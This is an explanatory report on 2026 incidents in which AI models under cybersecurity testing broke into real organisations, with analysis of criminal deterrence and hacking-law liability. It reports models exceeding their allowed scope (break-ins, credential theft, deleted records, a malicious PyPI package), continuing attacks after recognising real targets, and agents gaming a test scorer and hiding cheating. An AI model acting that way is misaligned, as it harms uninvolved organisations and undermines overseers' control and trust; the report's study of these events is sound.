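The review was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed its seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information, though METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The three reviewers spent six days on the premises and had some 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two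 models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have presented the agents' behaviour too favourably.

The review did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how its staff responded, which is the larger gap for legal purposes. The account of what people at the company knew, and when, still comes from OpenAI itself.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and within a day had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

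The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. As in OpenAI's tests, Anthropic had left off the safeguards against hacking it applies to its public products.

In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, the model identified the target as real in its reasoning and continued the attack.

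Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

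An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest break-in then known dated from April. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pressed the company on this, and his office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A fourth case, found in August, supports his criticism. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. One of them showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no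 further cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, which it defined more loosely than the law does, as a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

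The new explanation is based on experiments as well as a closer reading. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that better instructions might have prevented some of the harm. The September account also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the real company, whereas the July account had mentioned only that it took data.

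Both explanations implicate Anthropic. Under the first, the fault lies in how people set up the test. Under the second, it lies in behaviour that Anthropic had already seen in milder forms and described in its own publications, which would make it harder for the company to call the risk unforeseeable. However, Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks.

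### Tests run by other organisations

Irregular's faulty set-up also affected OpenAI. In another capture-the-flag exercise, an OpenAI model had been told it had no internet access. It broke into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's and used credentials it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August.

The same disclosure covered a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol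 and the rest by another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token another agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside companies and placed attack code on a publicly reachable server. The code was meant for the simulated network, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI therefore reported much less harm than Anthropic did, although its agents had open internet access from the start.

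### The facts that matter for liability

On 3 August Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The answer depends partly on whose intention counts and partly on facts that vary widely between cases. In the table, "detection" means discovery by the developer or tester unless the entry names the victim, and the last column shows the time from detection to public disclosure.

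| Case | Instruction | Safeguards | Prior warning | Harm | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Exploit a specified flaw in a test program | Fewer refusals; no classifiers or reasoning monitors | Escapes from May; alert on 27 June; server takeover found on 5 July | Loss of credentials, private code and test data; altered repository | Hugging Face: under 3 days; OpenAI: 8 days | Hugging Face: about 3 days; OpenAI: 2 days |
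| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Find a flag in a supposedly offline simulation | No hacking safeguards | None reported | Break-ins at third parties | About 7 months | Weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same | Same | Milder behaviour in earlier models | Loss of credentials and user data; deleted records | Up to 3 months | 6 days |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI | Same | Same | Same | Malicious code on 15 systems; break-in at a security company | Up to 3 months | 6 days |
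| Claude research model | Same | Same | Same | Break-in at one company | Up to 3 months | 6 days |
| OpenAI model, Irregular | Same | Reduced | None reported | Break-in at one website | Not disclosed | 6 days after Irregular's notice |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | Attack named simulated networks | No classifiers; internet access allowed | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Misuse of a token and outside services | Up to 3 days | 7 days |

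## How do human cybercriminals and AI systems compare as sources of harm?

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) notes that criminologists have mostly studied AI as a tool that people use to commit crimes. The paper also describes an older classification that includes crimes *by* AI, in which a system with some autonomy commits the unlawful act itself. One early example was a program that bought illegal goods online. The Hugging Face intrusion is a far larger example, whether or not it was legally a crime. There are now three sources of harm to compare: people working without AI, people using AI, and AI systems acting without instruction. They differ in how much damage they can do and in how they respond to the threat of punishment, on which criminal law depends.

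### Who causes the recorded losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers the online crimes that victims reported to the bureau. Reported losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and fraud accounted for 85% of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Most of this money went to people who deceived their victims rather than people who broke into computers. In the FBI's breakdown, investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, and business email scams, some of which begin with a break-in, cost them $3 billion. The two categories of data breach together cost about $1.7 billion, or 8% of the total.

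The FBI also reported AI-related crime separately for the first time. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, more than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The bureau warned that these figures may be too low, which seems likely because victims often cannot tell whether a stranger's messages came from a chatbot. CyberScoop points out that the totals also leave out crimes that victims never reported. But even if AI's true share were several times higher, people working without it would still have caused most of the recorded losses in 2025.

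The known harm from AI systems acting without instruction is tiny compared with the harm from human cybercriminals. The 2026 test incidents affected only a few organisations. This is weak evidence of future harm, because the models that caused the incidents are recent and better ones have already replaced them.

Europol describes a similar picture in *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026). It counted more than 120 ransomware brands (the names under which extortion gangs operate) active in 2025. It found that criminals were already using AI to write code and call-centre scripts, but it regarded AI agents as a "developing driver" of online fraud.

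Few cybercriminals seem to face a court. The FBI now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. The Home Office figures mentioned earlier average about thirteen defendants a year under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, but they are old and cover one statute in one jurisdiction, so they give only a rough idea of the odds of prosecution.

### Skill

Testers usually measure an AI model's hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the same task. Britain's AISI assigns each of its test tasks such a time, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a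 doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure their ability.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The two estimates agree fairly well, but neither is precise. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which lowers the scores. When Lyptus raised its own limit fivefold, the task length for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

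AI has also done well in direct contests with people. In one of the hardest hacking competitions of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of human entrants.

A real attack involves a long chain of tasks, so AISI also builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. AISI then built a much better protected network called Zero Energy and planted no route in it for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the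 two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, failed every time. In less than five months, OpenAI had produced models considerably better at hacking than the ones that had broken into Hugging Face.

The models were told only to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the fictional company's research network, and they devised new techniques along the way. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result shows that models can take over a well-configured network that nobody is guarding. A company with security staff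 on duty would have had hours to notice them.

The best human specialists may still be ahead of AI systems on the hardest work. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

Most criminals are not elite specialists, though, and AI makes a large difference to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist using stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier.

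A model has much the same skill whether or not anybody ordered the attack. A criminal adds the choice of victim and a plan for using what the model steals.

### Speed and number of targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers pretended to be a security firm doing defensive tests and split the work into harmless-looking pieces (Smith, 2025, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*). By Anthropic's estimate the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and at its peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also made up credentials and presented public information as secret, so the attackers could not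 simply trust its results.

The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report are faster and larger. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malicious programs against security products and rebuild any that were detected until the products no longer detected them.

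Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. In most of the operations, people picked the targets and went through the stolen data, which suggests that these steps still slow attacks down.

When an AI system acts without instruction, the number of attackers depends on how many copies of the model its developer is running. Some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one of the Claude models in the 2026 incidents scanned about 9,000 targets in a single test.

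### Cost per attempt

A typical successful run against Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz. The runs took a median of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. At $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a human expert's work.

Weaker models cost even less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also got less far, so the gap in cost per success is smaller than the gap in cost per attempt. Some attackers avoid paying by using stolen access. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access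 keys from a victim's suppliers and used one for about three weeks of further attacks, presumably at the owner's expense.

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers at the same prices. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws using recent models, and Hugging Face had help from AI in detecting its intruders. So many serious flaws emerged in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guesses that the main effect behind the scenes has been to bring in more people and money to fix software.

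However, a defender who finds a flaw still has to get the fix onto everyone's computers, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose makers publish security fixes before users receive them. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Cheap AI therefore helps defenders most when they can also distribute fixes quickly.

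### Motive

Money is the main motive for cyberattacks, according to Europol, although states increasingly use criminal gangs for disruption. A motive makes a human attacker somewhat predictable. Extortionists look for victims who can pay, and the Russian group in Anthropic's report concentrated on Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Security advisers can ask a client to consider who would gain from attacking it.

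That question is much less useful when an AI system acts without instruction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI's test would score their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because the company's website had the same name as a fictional target. Neither victim could have told from its own business that it was at risk.

In some respects, an AI attacker is less dangerous than a criminal. Criminals may demand ransoms, sell data and return to extort victims who have already paid, but the agents in the 2026 incidents did none of these things. But a different task could have led them to more sensitive data than the test-related datasets they opened at Hugging Face.

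### Tracing the attacker

Human criminals work hard to hide. Europol describes them sending traffic through chains of servers in several countries and through hijacked household devices. Service providers have often deleted their records by the time investigators ask for them. Cryptomixer, a service that disguised the origin of more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin, ran from 2016 until police shut it down in November 2025.

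People also make mistakes. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report left the address of their own server and several access tokens exposed. Investigators have traditionally also treated an attack's sophistication as a clue to who was behind it, because only a few groups could carry out the most sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's investigators no longer consider this clue reliable, since AI gives a lone operator similar abilities.

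However, a criminal who uses a closed model leaves a record with its developer. Anthropic could describe these operations in such detail because they had passed through its systems. The developer sees nothing when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own machine. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

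How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, based its estimate on the newer GLM-5.3. If a gap of that size persists, criminals could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, with no developer monitoring how they use it.

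AI systems acting without instruction can leave better evidence than human intruders do. The Hugging Face intrusion left a log of the agents' actions and transcripts of their reasoning. Prosecutors rarely have comparable evidence about a human suspect. But the transcripts belong to the developer, so Hugging Face could not consult them to identify its attacker. Developers can also miss incidents, as Anthropic at first did with one of its own cases.

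### How the threat of punishment works on people

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they make other decisions, by comparing what they stand to gain and lose. In its simplest form, his model predicts that a person will offend when

G > p × F

Here G is the gain from the crime after costs, p is the probability of punishment and F is its severity. Both G and F can be expressed in money, with F including the sum a person would pay to avoid prison. G can also include the value of things other than money, such as a spy's secrets or an activist's publicity. Becker's full version also allows for attitudes to risk, so a higher chance of punishment and a harsher punishment may not deter equally well.

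Suppose a gang without AI can attack 25 companies a year. Each attack costs $20,000 in skilled labour, one in ten succeeds, and each success brings in $300,000. The gang would earn $750,000 and spend $500,000, so G is $250,000. If its members face a 10% chance of a punishment as bad as losing $3 million, p × F is $300,000. The expected punishment exceeds the gain, so it deters the gang.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, close to the price of a run against Zero Energy. With the same 25 targets, G rises to $745,000 and the gang attacks. To deter it again, the authorities would have to raise the chance of punishment to about 25% or make the punishment about two and a half times as severe.

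The gang would probably not stop at 25 targets, because low costs also make it worthwhile to attack victims who pay little. In the last column of the table, it attacks 1,000 small businesses. Only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each success brings in much less, and the size of the campaign raises the chance of punishment to 25%. The campaign is still profitable, but at the old cost per attempt it would have lost $19 million before any punishment.

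| | Without AI | With AI, same targets | With AI, small targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 25 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $20,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Success rate | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Income per success | $300,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Net gain (G) | $250,000 | $745,000 | $800,000 |
| Chance of punishment (p) | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Severity (F) | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
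| Expected punishment (p × F) | $300,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Prediction | No attack | Attack | Attack |

These numbers are invented, and real criminals don't know their chances of arrest so precisely. But Europol's account of illegal online markets suggests that some criminals respond to risk. In June 2025, police in several countries closed Archetyp Market, a large drug market, and arrested its administrator in Barcelona. Two other big markets shut down soon afterwards, and Europol thinks their administrators may have taken users' money and disappeared rather than risk seizure. The trade continued, and a new market called BlackOps, which opened in July, had almost 64,000 listings by the end of November.

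The threat of punishment deters attackers much less when their own government protects them. Members of a state-sponsored group who never travel abroad may have almost no chance of being punished, so longer sentences from a foreign court can do little to deter them.

### An attacker that bears no punishment

Campedelli asks whether theories of crime developed for people will also explain the behaviour of AI agents. Becker's model fits AI agents badly. The agent in the port case, which moved its owner's containers to the front of the queue, has no money to forfeit and no liberty to lose. F is therefore zero, and so is p × F, even if punishment is certain. Any progress towards the agent's goal outweighs that, so a legislature cannot deter it by doubling the sentence for hacking.

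A developer can shut a model down or retrain it, and some models might behave well to avoid this. But a model can also try to avoid it by hiding its misconduct, as people do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to avoid being caught cheating by a scorer.

A model may follow the law without fearing it. In Anthropic's reruns, Claude Opus 4.7 became more restrained when it had information that nobody had authorised an attack, although it faced no penalty for attacking. Whether a model receives such information, and whether its training has taught it to care, depends on people's earlier decisions.

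Developers also have powers over closed models that no state has over criminals. They can watch what a model does, correct it or withdraw it from use. A correction can reach every copy they control, whereas police have to find each gang separately. AISI used a similar power over its own tests after its agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it had resumed most of its testing.

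None of this is possible once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is when deciding whether to release the weights. After that, the law has to rely on the people who run the model.

For AI systems acting without instruction, then, deterrence can work only through people's earlier choices, such as whether to release a model, connect it to the internet or monitor it. Becker's model applies to those choices in the ordinary way. Suppose that monitoring a test would cost a developer $100,000, and that its managers see a 2% chance that the unmonitored test will end in a break-in for which the company has to pay. The model predicts that they will pay for monitoring if the penalty exceeds $5 million. (Courts make a related comparison when they decide whether a company took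 reasonable care.)

The result depends heavily on the 2%. If nobody has ever seen a model escape from a test and attack a stranger, the managers might put the chance at one in 100,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to have the same effect. If the possibility never occurs to them, no penalty will affect their decision about monitoring, although a general fear of liability might lead them to look for dangers they have missed. This no longer applied to OpenAI when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, because some of its staff had already seen agents escape onto the internet.

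## Can hacking law reach a break-in that no human intended?

In July 2026, AI agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, copied its private code and altered one of its repositories. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids such acts, and Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a person who did the same would almost certainly face charges. But the statute generally requires that a person intended the acts, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended these.

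The CFAA's broadest offence applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Other offences deal with damage. How well these words fit an AI agent depends on who was using it and what they wanted from it:

| Element | Criminal tells an agent to break in | User's agent goes beyond its task | Developer's model breaks out of a test |
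|---|---|---|---|
| "Whoever" | The criminal | The user | Probably the developer |
| "Accesses" | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| "Intentionally" | Yes | Usually not | Not on the known facts |
| "Without authorization" | Yes | Yes, if the agent gets past a barrier | Yes |
| Information or damage | Usually | Usually | Yes, at Hugging Face |

### Criminals who use agents

Hacking law easily covers a criminal who tells an AI agent to break in, because that person wants the break-in to happen and knows that the victim has not agreed to it. Morris was convicted even though his worm picked its own targets. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, including people who use a child or an unsuspecting messenger. The group that used Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025 could not defend itself by pointing out that the AI did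 most of the work.

The criminal is also liable when an agent does more harm than planned. Suppose an extortionist orders an agent to copy a hospital's files, and the agent also crashes the hospital's systems. Under *Morris*, the deliberate entry is enough for liability, and the extortionist's state of mind about the crash affects only how serious the offence is.

Vague orders make harder cases. A trader might tell an agent to find out a rival's plans by any means, and then ask no questions. Courts can treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A jury could reasonably conclude that the trader met that test.

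### Amazon v. Perplexity

Most people who use AI agents are not criminals, and the leading court decision on agents is about online shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose "Assistant" can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued.

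On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. She barred it from using agents on Amazon's systems while the case continued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit had held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told a company to stay away. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated her order.

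The appeal judges began with the word "whoever". They took its definition, which lists individuals, companies and partnerships, from the firearms chapter in another part of the criminal code. They wrote that "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The court then asked who had entered Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court therefore held that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast,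 the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The court supported this reading with the rule of lenity, because Amazon's theory might have made ordinary people criminals for shopping with AI agents. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Amazon could sue in tort or enforce its terms of service against users. The case has not reached trial, so the ruling addresses only whether Amazon is likely to succeed.

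A different agent might produce a different result. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reports that the judges observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Cooley thinks a company might itself be accessing a website if it controlled its agent more closely or its servers contacted the site directly. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns of an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the provider becomes the one who acts.

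### Agents that go beyond their task

If the user does the accessing, the shipping company in the port case might have broken into forty ports. But a court could hold that the company did not access the ports' booking records, or did so without the necessary intention, because it had only set a goal, whereas Perplexity's users had asked for specific acts on a specific site.

A prosecutor might reply that it is no defence that the company did not know the access was unauthorised, because it did mean its agent to use the booking websites and *Morris* applied the word "intentionally" only to access. But *Morris* did not establish that such ignorance is no defence, because the dispute there was about damage. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) also weighs against the prosecutor's argument. In that case, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor accused of illegal prescribing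 knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised, since authorisation separates the crime from ordinary medicine. Authorisation plays the same role in hacking. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors are expected to show that the accused knew, when acting, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

The shipping company would therefore probably escape a CFAA conviction for the first night. But suppose a manager reads the agent's log in the morning, sees how it got past the login pages and restarts it. Restarting it with that knowledge puts her in a position close to that of a criminal who orders a break-in.

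An agent with a valid login can also exceed authorised access. An employee might give an agent her password so that it can collect sales figures, and the agent might open a folder of salaries that she isn't allowed to see. Under *Van Buren*, opening that folder deliberately would exceed authorised access because the folder is off limits to her. If she were allowed to open it, the agent would not exceed authorised access by doing so, whatever its reasons.

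### When the developer is the only user

*Amazon v. Perplexity* shifts responsibility from an agent's maker to its user, but in a developer's test the maker is also the user. OpenAI's staff started the runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in, set the tasks and supplied the computers. No customer gave the instructions, and OpenAI's systems did not reach the outside world through a customer's browser. The reasoning that helped Perplexity, which treats an agent as its user's tool, would therefore count against OpenAI, and a court that followed it could well find that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit decisions bind the federal courts.

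But the same reasoning makes intention harder to prove. The law firm ZwillGen reads the decision to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a computer. One of the agents wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in an email, a prosecutor could have used it against the company, because federal law usually attributes to a company the acts and intentions of employees doing their jobs. If the agent is a tool, it has no intentions to attribute to the company.

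At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The exercise shows how much criminal liability depends on the attacker being human. It does not show that OpenAI committed a crime, because a court applying the present law could not make that substitution.

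People came closer to ordering the break-in in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. But Anthropic's staff believed that the target was fictional and that the attack would stay inside a simulation. They intended the model to attack a machine it had permission to attack, much as someone who takes the wrong coat from a cloakroom intends to take his own.

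This also answers Schneier's question about how the Hugging Face case differs from the Morris worm. Morris wanted his worm to enter strangers' computers and misjudged what it would do there, while OpenAI misjudged whether its models would enter them at all.

### Is it reckless to switch off the safeguards?

OpenAI had weakened or switched off its safeguards, and it resumed the tests two days after discovering the takeover of its internal server. A jury might well call this reckless, and recklessness does appear in the CFAA. Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences of causing damage:

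| Clause | What the person must do | Required attitude to the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intent |
| (B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| (C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | None, but loss must also result |

In clause (B), recklessness applies only to the damage. The defendant must still have entered intentionally and without authorisation. Similarly, a man who leaves a guard dog untied may be reckless about whether it bites somebody, but he does not commit burglary if it runs into a neighbour's house. Clause (C) also requires intentional entry.

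Clause (A) does not require access, which makes it useful against worms and floods of traffic. OpenAI's staff knowingly started programs that sent hostile commands. They may have wanted to damage the test machines, which they were entitled to do, but there is no sign that they wanted to damage Hugging Face's.

*Morris* does not help the prosecution here. The Second Circuit held the defendant responsible for damage he had not intended because he had intended the entry. To convict OpenAI for its missing safeguards, a court would have to extend that reasoning to an entry nobody intended, and the rule of lenity would weigh against doing so.

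### Suing under the CFAA

Victims can also sue under the statute. For a claim that information was taken, Cooley lists the usual elements: intentional access, a lack of authorisation, information obtained from a protected computer and a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Under the statute, loss includes the cost of responding to an attack and restoring systems, so Hugging Face's work rebuilding its machines would probably meet the $5,000 threshold.

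A claimant has to prove these things only on the balance of probabilities, but still has to prove intention. Congress also ruled out CFAA lawsuits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. A claim that a developer had trained its model carelessly would fall under that exclusion, so the victim would do better to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal judge in Georgia let a car owner's civil CFAA claim proceed, even though Porsche presumably did not want to break its customers' cars. The owner alleged that an over-the-air update had made his car's communication system restart endlessly. On his account, someone had deliberately sent the update to the computers it damaged. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that sent a faulty agent to its customers' machines without permission, whereas OpenAI did not deliberately send anything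 to Hugging Face.

No court is likely to decide the point in that case, because Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A lawsuit could have let Hugging Face's lawyers demand OpenAI's internal records of what its staff knew and decided.

### Does repetition turn an accident into knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI lawyer, told Johnson that only the first organisation whose models did this could claim ignorance, and that after a second, third or fourth break-in, another would be at least "knowing". OpenAI's agents had already taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May 2026 to share test answers, Newsroom America reports, and OpenAI did not disclose either case until outside researchers had found it. By October, Senator Josh Hawley could also cite attacks that affected the Australian government and several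 US federal bodies, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

Most of the other experts doubt that a prosecution would succeed. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Ohm told the same Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law in some cases. He seems to agree with Bailey about the law as it stands, though he may sound like Kajunju's ally.

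Ryan Calo of the University of Washington also thinks a criminal case would probably fail. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he said a company would have to be "at least reckless", by which he meant that it was "substantially certain" the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. This standard is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness, and substantial certainty is hard to show for any one test.

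Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of why. Its first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. An engineer starting a single run under the same conditions would have had good reason to expect nothing to happen. But if each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in over another 141,006 runs would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^141,006 ≈ 99.8%

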